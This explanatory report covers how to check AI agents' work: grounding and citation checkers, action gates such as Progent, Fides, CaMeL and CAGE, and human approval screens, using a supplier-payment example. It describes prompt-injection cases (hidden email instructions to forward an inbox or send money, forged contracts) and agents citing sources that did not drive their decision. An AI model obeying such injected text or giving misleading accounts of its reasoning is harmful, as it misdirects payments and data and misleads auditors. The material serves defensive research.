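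As agents improve, a larger share of a checker's flags will be false, even if the checker stays exactly as good. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, the share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. For a checker with the rates in the example, 27% of the flags on GPT-4's answers would be right, compared with 89% on Llama's.

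Newer checkers have the same problem. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and, based on its balanced accuracy of 73.8%, rejected about 38% of the supported ones. At those rates it would flag about 408 of the company's 1,000 claims, and only 43 of those would be unsupported. Routine claims about invoices may be easier to judge than the ones in that test, but a company should measure this before it lets a flag stop a payment.

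### Scores on the main tests

LLM-AggreFact is the standard test for single claims. Its 11 datasets include summaries of dialogues, Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources, and answers to experts' questions in 32 fields (*HalluGuard*, 2025). On the full set of about 29,300 claims, *ThinknCheck* (2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 78.1% for a small model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The largest version of *MiniCheck* scored 77.4% and GPT-4o scored 75.9%.

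Such small differences mean little because some of the labels are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous, such as a claim that gives 1,000 where the document gives 1,000.3. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, *MiniCheck* fell from second to fifth among nine models.

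*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the cleaned examples and reported macro-F1, which averages a score for supported claims with one for unsupported claims. The paper's own model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.4, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 and *MiniCheck* scored 80.7. The gap between the top two could easily be chance, since the test had only about 1,200 examples. The difference in cost is much clearer, at 10 cents for the paper's model and $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

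The cleaned labels may make the models look slightly more accurate than they are. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label by hand only if at least one of four models disagreed with it, so mistakes that all four models shared with the human annotators remain.

RAGTruth tests checkers on whole answers. It contains 17,790 answers from six models released in 2023, and people marked every unsupported word or phrase. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that unsupported content is much more common in some RAGTruth tasks than in others. A checker could therefore score well partly by recognising the task.

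A newer test, TRIVIA+, has much longer documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had up to six people label each sentence, because even trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time.

FACTS Grounding mainly ranks the models that write answers. Google DeepMind (2024) released the original version, which has 1,719 tasks that require a model to answer from a given document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Other models judge whether each answer is grounded, so the ranking depends on their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judge models with human ratings of 320 answers. The published scores imply that 68 of those answers were ungrounded. GPT-5, one of the judges, caught 46 of them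 but wrongly flagged 69 grounded answers. Its verdicts were correct 72% of the time, while accepting every answer would have been correct 79% of the time.

| Test | Checker | Unsupported answers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 48% |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Small model trained on RAGTruth | 70% | 64% |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 60% |
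| FACTS Grounding v2 | GPT-5 | 68% | 40% |
| FACTS Grounding v2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 44% |

Si and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 89.2 for GPT-5.2 on RAGTruth, which looks far better than anything in the table, but their version has fewer than a hundred examples, each a single claim, and nearly half are unsupported. Checking those claims is much easier than finding one unsupported sentence in a long answer when most answers are fine.

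Checkers do worse on long documents. Chen and colleagues measured this on TRIVIA+ using F1, which combines the two percentages in the table into one score between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.72 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones, and some other methods dropped to about 0.5. Five thousand characters is about two pages, and many supplier contracts are longer.

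A checker's score also depends on where the test errors come from. One trained checker scored 0.996 on errors that a model had written on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models had made naturally. *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, from Arize, which sells testing software, reports instead that artificial errors were much harder to detect than natural ones. A company that tests its checker by planting errors could therefore get a score that is misleadingly high or low.

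### Law and science

To test grounding checks, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, had GPT-4o subtly change answers that lawyers had checked. One original answer said that a party may stop preserving evidence once the case is over or a lawsuit no longer seems likely. The altered version said the party could stop as soon as it had filed a motion to dismiss, which could lead a client to destroy evidence while the case is still going on. The best checker reached a macro-F1 of 0.8. Newer models would probably do better, but the score may not carry over to the mistakes a legal assistant makes on its own, because these errors were planted.

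Checkers trained on general text can do no better than chance on specialised material. The *MiniCheck* model that scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact scored 50% on a set of scientific claims, where the reasoning model in *ThinknCheck* reached 64.7%. A hospital or law firm therefore needs to test a checker on its own documents rather than rely on a general score.

### Citations in research agents

Research agents search the web and write reports with links to their sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations that supported their claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would miss most of the unsupported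 claims.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine many pages. Two models are a small sample, but this is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality.

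Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Different counting rules probably explain part of the spread. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and count a claim as failed when the judge is uncertain.

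When several agents produce a report together, a score for the final text doesn't show which agent made a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes sampling sentences from each agent's output and calculating an error rate for each agent. An engineer could then tell whether the searching agent or the writing agent needs fixing.

### False and outdated sources

Suppose a 2023 contract sets a price of 40 euros and a 2026 amendment lowers it to 36. If the agent cites the old contract, its claim that the price is 40 euros passes the grounding check. If a fraudster puts a forged amendment in the shared folder and the agent cites it, a claim that matches the forgery also passes.

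High benchmark scores don't show that a checker can catch false claims in its source document. LLM-AggreFact, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ all count a checker as correct when it accepts a false claim that the document supports. Chen and colleagues say that they measure consistency with the document, not truth.

The usual remedy is to restrict which documents count as evidence. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models rated the accuracy of claims. The models did badly from memory, and still did badly with web search and extra reasoning. Access to carefully selected evidence helped more than a smarter model. This supports the remedy in general, but the study concerned fact-checking, not attackers who plant documents.

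For the supplier payment, the company could accept prices only from contracts in its archive, and have the software reject any that have expired or been replaced. A forger would then need to get a fake contract into the archive, so agents that read outside emails shouldn't be able to write to it.

### Omissions

The contract may also allow the company to deduct 5% if a delivery is late. If last month's delivery was late and the contract agent reports only the price and the quantity, every sentence in its report passes the check, and the company overpays by 2,400 euros. A check that starts from the agent's claims doesn't cover a clause that the agent left out. Arize lists incompleteness among the hardest errors for models to detect.

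One remedy is to check each answer against a list of facts it must contain. Cheng and colleagues had people write down the essential facts for a set of questions about images, and a model then marked which of them each answer included. The model's verdicts matched those of human raters fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 72. Writing a list for every question takes a lot of work, but payments are repetitive, so the company could write one list for all of them: price, quantity, discounts, penalties and due date.

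FACTS Grounding uses a simpler remedy, disqualifying answers that avoid the question. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this, but the reply is useless. Disqualification catches vague answers like this, but would probably miss a detailed report that omits one clause.

Repairing an output can create new omissions that the pass rate doesn't show. In *VERITYGATE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote its output after a rule-based checker rejected some of the claims. The share of claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of verified claims per example fell by about half a claim.

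### Sums and inferences across documents

Suppose two delivery notes record 1,200 and 900 units, and the contract agent reports a total of 2,100. As with the 48,000 euros, a checker that reads one document at a time will reject that total, and a checker that reads both notes may still get the sum wrong.

The benchmark HoVer tests claims that depend on combining several facts. In Si and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9 on HoVer and averaged 86.1 across all the tests, while *MiniCheck* scored 74.9 and averaged 80.7. FACTS Grounding provides little evidence about such claims, because its designers told its task writers to avoid mathematical and logical reasoning.

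To address this, Seo and colleagues train small checkers on artificial examples that require several steps of reasoning. Their model scored 80.3 on HoVer, more than five points above *MiniCheck*, though the two models' averages across all the tests were almost the same. Splitting claims into smaller ones had much less effect. Si and colleagues tried it with ten checkers, and no checker's average changed by more than half a point. Ordinary code that adds up the figures in the delivery notes is cheaper and more reliable than any of these models, provided the software extracts the right numbers.

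### Citations added after the answer

An agent can reach a conclusion for one reason and cite another. The purchasing agent might decide to pay 48,000 euros because an email sounded urgent, and only then look for documents to cite. If the contract and the delivery note happen to support the amount, the grounding check passes. An auditor would conclude that the agent had worked from the contract, and the company wouldn't discover that an urgent email can trigger a payment.

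The proposed remedy is to have the model select its evidence before writing, or cite sources as it writes, instead of adding citations to finished text. Onweller and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues, which found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how many of the citations are correct. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because a citation can be correct without influencing the answer. An agent could also select passages that suit a conclusion it has already reached.

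A more direct test is to run the agent again with a different price in the contract. If it still proposes 48,000 euros, the contract probably didn't affect its decision. The second run roughly doubles the cost, so this test makes most sense as an occasional audit or for very large payments.

### Can a model judge the output of a similar model?

Many companies use one large model to write and a similar one to check. Critics worry that a model will approve text that resembles its own. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias, and use judges from two companies to reduce it. *VERITYGATE* found that a GPT-4o judge's verdicts also depended partly on the order in which it received the material.

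The critics' best evidence is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who scored the same checkers against human labels and against labels from a large model. A large-model judge with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's. A smaller, specially trained checker scored 0.66 and 0.71. A company that used model-made labels would conclude that the judge was 22 points better than the small checker, when the real difference was 3.

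People make many mistakes too. Seo and colleagues reviewed 344 examples in which a model had disagreed with the human label and other models had found its reasoning sound. The human label was wrong in 117 and the model was wrong in 68, with the rest ambiguous. Arize reports 92% accuracy for a group of models and 85% for human annotators. Model judges also improve when they are given examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* found that a judge's verdicts were substantially better when it saw errors that people had marked, and in Seo and colleagues' tests, worked examples helped 11 of 12 models.

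Cheng and colleagues also found that, on a separate test of general knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the models in the same order as a panel of judges from three companies. But Gemini was given the correct answer to each question, and comparing two short answers is much easier than searching a contract for support. A judge can also rank models correctly while making many mistakes on individual answers.

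These findings are compatible. A good model may well judge a claim as accurately as one tired annotator, but its agreement with a similar model is poor evidence that either is right. A company can reasonably use a model as its checker, but it needs people to measure the checker's accuracy. They have to review claims that passed as well as those the checker flagged, or they won't find the ones it missed. This takes a lot of work because missed claims can be rare. In the example with 1,000 claims, only 10 of the 865 that passed were unsupported, so a random sample of 100 passed claims would contain about one.

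## How does an action gate decide what may run?

A grounding check can confirm that the company owes the supplier 48,000 euros, but not that the purchasing agent may send that sum today to an account nobody at the company has seen before. The action gate decides that, and it has to do so without also stopping ordinary invoices.

### Which actions need scrutiny?

A company can sort actions by whether it can undo them, how large they are, how many people or systems they affect, and who receives the money or data. The tool's name isn't enough to classify an action, because "send payment" covers both a 5 euro refund and a 48,000 euro transfer.

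| Action by the purchasing agent | Reversible? | Size | Reach | Destination | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contract | Nothing to undo | One document | Nobody else | The agent itself | Allow |
| Email a supplier a question | No | One message | One supplier | Address on file | Allow |
| Pay 4,800 euros | With difficulty | Small | One supplier | Registered account | Allow |
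| Pay 48,000 euros | With difficulty | Large | One supplier | Unknown account | Escalate |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | One entry | Every later payment to that supplier | The company's own register | Deny |

A wrong change to a supplier's bank details affects one entry and takes a minute to reverse, but every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong place until someone reverses it. It therefore makes sense for the gate to decide based on an action's most worrying property rather than an average of all its properties.

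The gate also needs the exact details of the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them for several kinds of action. For a data disclosure, they include the fields, the recipient and the channel, and for a software release, a fingerprint of the files and where the software will run.

### A policy for the supplier payment

A short policy for the payment might use all four of the gate's outcomes (allow, deny, rewrite and escalate):

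1. Deny the payment if the caller isn't the purchasing agent.
2. Deny it if the invoice isn't in the ledger or already has a payment.
3. Escalate it if the receiving account isn't the supplier's account in the register.
4. Escalate it if the amount is above 10,000 euros.
5. Rewrite the payment date if it differs from the invoice's due date.
6. Allow the payment if the amount matches the invoice.
7. Deny everything else.

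The gate applies the first rule that matches. After a rewrite, it starts again from rule 1 because it hasn't checked the changed payment yet.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks to pay a 4,800 euro invoice today into the registered account. Rules 1 to 4 don't apply. The invoice is due on the 30th, so rule 5 changes the payment date. On the second pass, rule 6 allows the payment.

The agent then passes on the emailed request to pay 48,000 euros into a new account. The invoice is genuine and unpaid, but rule 3 holds the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier.

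Later the agent loses its record of the 4,800 euro payment and requests the payment again. The new request has a valid signature and the right account, but the ledger already shows a payment for that invoice, so the gate denies it under rule 2.

Rule 7 covers gaps in the policy. If the agent misreads 4,800 as 8,400, none of the first six rules matches, so Rule 7 stops the payment.

Letting a gate move a payment date is fairly safe, but if it silently replaced an unknown account with the registered one, it would hide an attempt to redirect the money.

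### Rules on tool names and arguments

The sample policy mostly checks the tool and its arguments. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the task, run a substitute action or make the model reconsider.

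The rule is easy to read because a separate function works out who counts as family. If the user's son is called Bob and the function checks only for that name, a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would also go through. The company therefore has to trust these functions as well as the rules. Its developers normally write both, though a model can draft them.

Rules for the whole company can't anticipate every task. An agent that is summarising emails has no reason to send one, while an agent that is answering a supplier does. Progent therefore uses a model to write a policy for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

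1. The policy model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The change widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model limits Slack messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
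4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if it fools the model into proposing a rule that permits this, the change is a widening and needs approval.

An SMT solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, determines whether a change is a widening. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

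A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This resembles the attenuation rule for delegated authority, applied to one agent over time. The solver compares only the two policies, so the wording of an email can't influence the result.

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it also returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. A company can add permanent rules that the model can't override. Progent still depends on the user's request being trustworthy and on the judgment of whoever approves requests to loosen the rules. That person may struggle to tell a legitimate request from a malicious one, because in the example both come from emails.

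### Rules on where data came from

A gate can also check where an account number came from, accepting one from the supplier register and treating one from an email as suspect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system that gives data one label marking it as trusted or untrusted and another listing who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. For example, if Anna and Ben may read the contract, and Ben and Carla may read the delivery note, only Ben may read a summary of both.

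Fides uses these labels in two main rules. A consequential action may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is on its list.

On its own, the first rule would stop the purchasing agent from making any payments once it had read a single email. Fides therefore replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, such as "email 1", which the main model can pass to other tools without reading the text itself. If the main model needs information from the email, it can send a question to a second model that has no tools. The system can restrict the second model's output to yes or no.

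A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, even though it can't contain a hidden instruction or an account number. If the question is whether the supplier has asked for payment, one wrong yes may be enough for a fraud to succeed.

CaMeL is based on a similar idea. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes it as separating an agent's sequence of steps from untrusted data, with the program that runs the steps limiting where data may go. The steps come from the user's request, so an email can supply a value but can't add a payment step. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent sits between the agent and its tools.

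In both systems, developers write the policy by labelling data sources and setting limits for tools. They have to trust those labels, the user's request and the program that enforces the limits. If the company marks a shared folder as trusted and a supplier can upload files to it, a forged contract from that supplier also counts as trusted.

### A permit for one exact action

The first two approaches decide which kinds of action an agent may take. Wu and colleagues instead propose a permit that covers one exact action and works once. They call it an execution grant. Their worked example is a request to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to one approved recipient:

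1. A trusted service records the request, with its limits and a period of 1,000 seconds in which it is valid.
2. The agent proposes one complete action, a payment of 7,500 USDC to that recipient with a maximum fee of 25. It can't leave any detail for later.
3. The gate checks the proposal against the recorded request and two sets of company rules. The root policy caps payments at 10,000 and requires proof that the recipient is on the approved list and that the account has enough money. The operational policy, which changes more often, lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires enough people to have approved the payment.
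4. If all the evidence is valid, the gate issues the grant. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to a denial.
5. The payment service checks the conditions again, uses up the grant and makes the payment.

If anyone changes the recipient after step 4, the service refuses the payment because it no longer matches the grant. The operational policy can add conditions to those in the root policy but can't remove any, so a careless change to everyday rules can't lift the company's basic limits.

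Administrators write both sets of rules, and the user's request sets the limits for the task. The design starts from the recorded request, so the gate can issue a valid grant for the wrong payment if the record misstates what the user wanted. The company also has to trust the evidence and the payment service, and make sure no payment can bypass the gate.

Oracle describes a looser version, a prototype that restricts an agent to a task for a limited time. If a user asks for this month's sales report, the agent can read it. The agent can't delete it, even if the user could, because deletion isn't part of the request. It also can't read another team's report if company policy forbids that, even when reading it seems to fit the request.

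### Decisions when a tool's answer may be wrong

All of these gates can apply a sound rule to a faulty record. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proposes a gate that allows an action only if it would still be safe if the data contained plausible errors.

In one example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, below the 0.60 limit for credit checks. But the score may have come from a sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52, and an up-to-date score could be as much as 0.10 higher.

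| Possible error | Score | Limit | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Old score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

Each error is harmless alone, so a gate that tests them separately would approve the transaction. CAGE tests the combinations and sends this one to a person. In this example, the rule for approval is:

score + largest plausible drift ≤ limit, for every plausible source

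With these numbers, scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50 pass every separate check but fail the combined one. The width of that range equals the drift or the gap between the limits, whichever is smaller.

The company writes the policy as rules that software can evaluate. If nobody can state the rule, CAGE can train a model on past decisions, but CAGE's guarantee then covers the trained model, not the policy the company had in mind. The company also has to decide which mix-ups and how much drift to treat as plausible, and it has to trust the software that assembles the records. CAGE doesn't address prompt injection. Delattre and colleagues found that CaMeL and CAGE each blocked a case that the other allowed.

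### What the gates block and what they cost

The usual test for the first two approaches is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and in one attack, a thief hides an instruction for the agent to send them as much money as possible.

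AgentDojo measures the share of user tasks the agent completes (utility) and the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved (attack success). It scores both with ordinary code that checks the state of the simulated accounts afterwards. A model acting as judge would be less reliable, because an injected instruction could fool it too.

The table includes results from other tests where a system has no AgentDojo result here.

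| System and date of result | Test | Harmful actions | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, 2025 | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Fides, 2025 | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 152 to 0 | Tasks completed fell from 84% to 50% |
| AgentSpec, 2025 | Household robot | Completed hazardous tasks fell to 0 in all ten categories | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
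| CaMeL, 2026 | AgentDyn | No successful attacks | No tasks completed |
| Execution grants, 2026 | 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous uses of one grant | Only one use succeeded in each trial | Not measured |
| CAGE, 2026 | Card transactions | No unsafe approvals within the assumed errors | 57% of decisions cleared without review |

The Progent result is impressive because the test automatically approved every change that widened the policy, as a careless user might. With a person reviewing the policies, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were widenings, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

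Fides cost much more useful work. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was also subject to the security rules. Against an agent with no rules, Fides lost ground in every environment:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o | No rules | Rules, without hiding text | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
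| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures happened because the model mixed up placeholders or called tools it didn't need. Using OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules block on purpose, so a better model won't help. Paying an invoice that arrived by email is much the same kind of task.

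The zero-attack result also came from a favourable setup. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels covered every attack in the benchmark. A company labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. Costa and colleagues also checked the attacks that AgentDojo still counted as successful, and excluded them as scoring errors or actions the policy permitted.

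Newer tests suggest that the 2025 results overstated how well the defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with more realistic tasks, in which the agent must revise its plan and sometimes follow helpful instructions in what it reads. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks as fully specified. In the rest, the request leaves open which action to take or which values to use, which is a serious problem for any gate that works out its limits from the request.

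*AutoDojo* also reports that on AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the models tested. This result may be partly unfair to CaMeL, which needs extensive policies written for each environment, though a company using it would have to write those policies too.

Models have also become harder to fool. In Shi and colleagues' test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no gate and 0.5% with Progent. As models improve, a gate will stop fewer attacks but may block about as much useful work as before. However, AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails once attackers adapt.

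### Harm that a gate can let through

A gate may allow a message without checking its content. Suppose a thief's email makes the agent tell the finance director that a supplier has confirmed its new account. The director is an approved recipient, so the gate allows the message. Progent doesn't cover such attacks. Fides can stop confidential data from reaching the wrong person, but it doesn't check whether a message is true. It can require a message's text to come from trusted data, but that rule would prevent the agent from sending anyone a summary of an outside email.

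Policies are also incomplete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Models make mistakes too. The AgentSpec rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the household robot caught about 71% of the hazards.

The effect of a missing rule depends on whether the gate blocks or allows actions by default. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a missing rule usually blocks a legitimate call. An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition match, so an action that no rule covers will run. Blocking by default is better for payments.

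Facts can also change between the check and the action. The gate might confirm that an account is in the register, and a clerk might remove the account two seconds later, just before the bank pays.

Checking again just before paying shortens the gap between check and payment but doesn't close it. Wu and colleagues require the final check, the use of the grant and the payment to be one indivisible step. A bank can do this for its own balances. It is harder when the company holds the register and the bank holds the money, because neither controls both. The company could lock the register entry until the bank replies, but this would delay other work.

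Old data causes a similar problem. Delattre and colleagues found that about 5% of values in their card data had drifted by more than the 0.10 allowance after roughly 10 seconds. The share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as they permitted older data. They recommend fetching the values again when the gate decides.

### Fixed rules or learned classifiers?

Every system above except the trained version of CAGE makes its final decision with fixed rules. The alternative is a learned classifier, a model trained on examples to recognise attacks or harmful actions.

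The argument for fixed rules is that they give the same answer every time, an engineer can read them, and a cleverly worded email can't change how they work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three classifiers trained to detect prompt injection. All three did badly on AgentDojo, missing attacks and flagging harmless text. The classifiers may do well on data like their training examples, but attackers have every reason to send something different.

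Defenders of classifiers can reply that fixed rules still depend on a model's judgement, since in Progent a model writes the policy for each task. Rules also protect poorly against a dishonest user, because Progent and Fides both treat the user's request as trusted. If an employee asks an agent to invoice a customer for goods that never existed, a policy based on the request will permit the invoice, whereas a classifier could recognise the fraud. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a learned model to check each tool call before it runs, and its test sets include AgentHarm, in which users ask agents to commit fraud, harassment and cybercrime.

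Some decisions also can't be reduced to a written rule. Amounts and dates can't fully define a fraudulent card payment, so Delattre and colleagues trained two gates on real fraud labels. One cleared 72% of legitimate transactions but let through 41% of fraud when under attack. The stricter one let through only 4.4% of fraud but cleared just 40% of legitimate transactions. A company might accept those error rates for card payments it could refund, but the gates would be poor protection for a 48,000 euro transfer.

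For supplier payments, the argument for fixed rules seems stronger, because the company can state most of its requirements in terms of accounts, invoices and amounts. A classifier can still help if it can escalate payments that the rules allow but can't release ones that they deny. An attacker who fooled the classifier would still have to satisfy the rules, though the classifier's false alarms would take up employees' time.

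## When does human approval make an action safer?

When an action gate escalates the 48,000 euro payment, it holds the money until an employee approves or rejects the request. This makes the payment safer only if the employee can recognise a bad request and has time to check for one. Both depend on what the approval screen shows and how many requests each person receives.

### What the approver needs to see

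The gate could show either of these screens for the same payment:

| | Short screen | Full screen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The purchasing agent wants to use "send payment" | Pay 48,000 euros today for invoice 318, to the account ending 7702 |
| Effect | Not shown | The money goes to an account the company has never paid, and may be hard to recover |
| Source | Not shown | Amount: contract and delivery note. Account: this morning's email. The supplier register lists an account ending 1145 |
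| Alternatives | Allow or deny | Phone the supplier on the number on file, hold the payment until its due date, or reject it |

An employee who sees only the short screen has to guess. The full screen shows that the email and the register don't match, and it offers a safer option than approving. The gate should fill in the full screen from its own records, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring description. Like an execution grant, the approval should cover only the exact details shown.

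Many real prompts look more like the short screen. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the tool and the recipient are permitted.

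| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

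Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at a company where unsafe requests are rare, because they would have less reason to stay alert.

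### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most of the commands are harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to promote an automated reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, and those who reached 50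 prompts may have been the hastier ones. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low rejection rate.

Many people also turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking.

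Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. Those who had a model screen the actions first blocked 54%, and those who set standing rules in advance blocked 40%. The group that set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval. Some of these approvals may reflect real preferences, since most people in all three groups were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

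In its August 2026 post, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval causes "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which thieves send someone login notifications until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST also warns that an agent's requests for input can become a way to collect passwords. It says the solutions in development include approved "flight plans", which let a person agree to a set of actions in advance.

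### How many requests can people review?

Suppose a company has 50 agents that each make 200 tool calls a day, or 10,000 in total. The table shows how much reviewing this creates, using the median times from Hossain and colleagues' study and assuming a phone call to a supplier takes ten minutes.

| Share escalated | Requests a day | Short screen (16.3 seconds) | Full screen (33.2 seconds) | Phone call (10 minutes) |
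|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 45 hours | 92 hours | 1,667 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 83 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 14 minutes | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |

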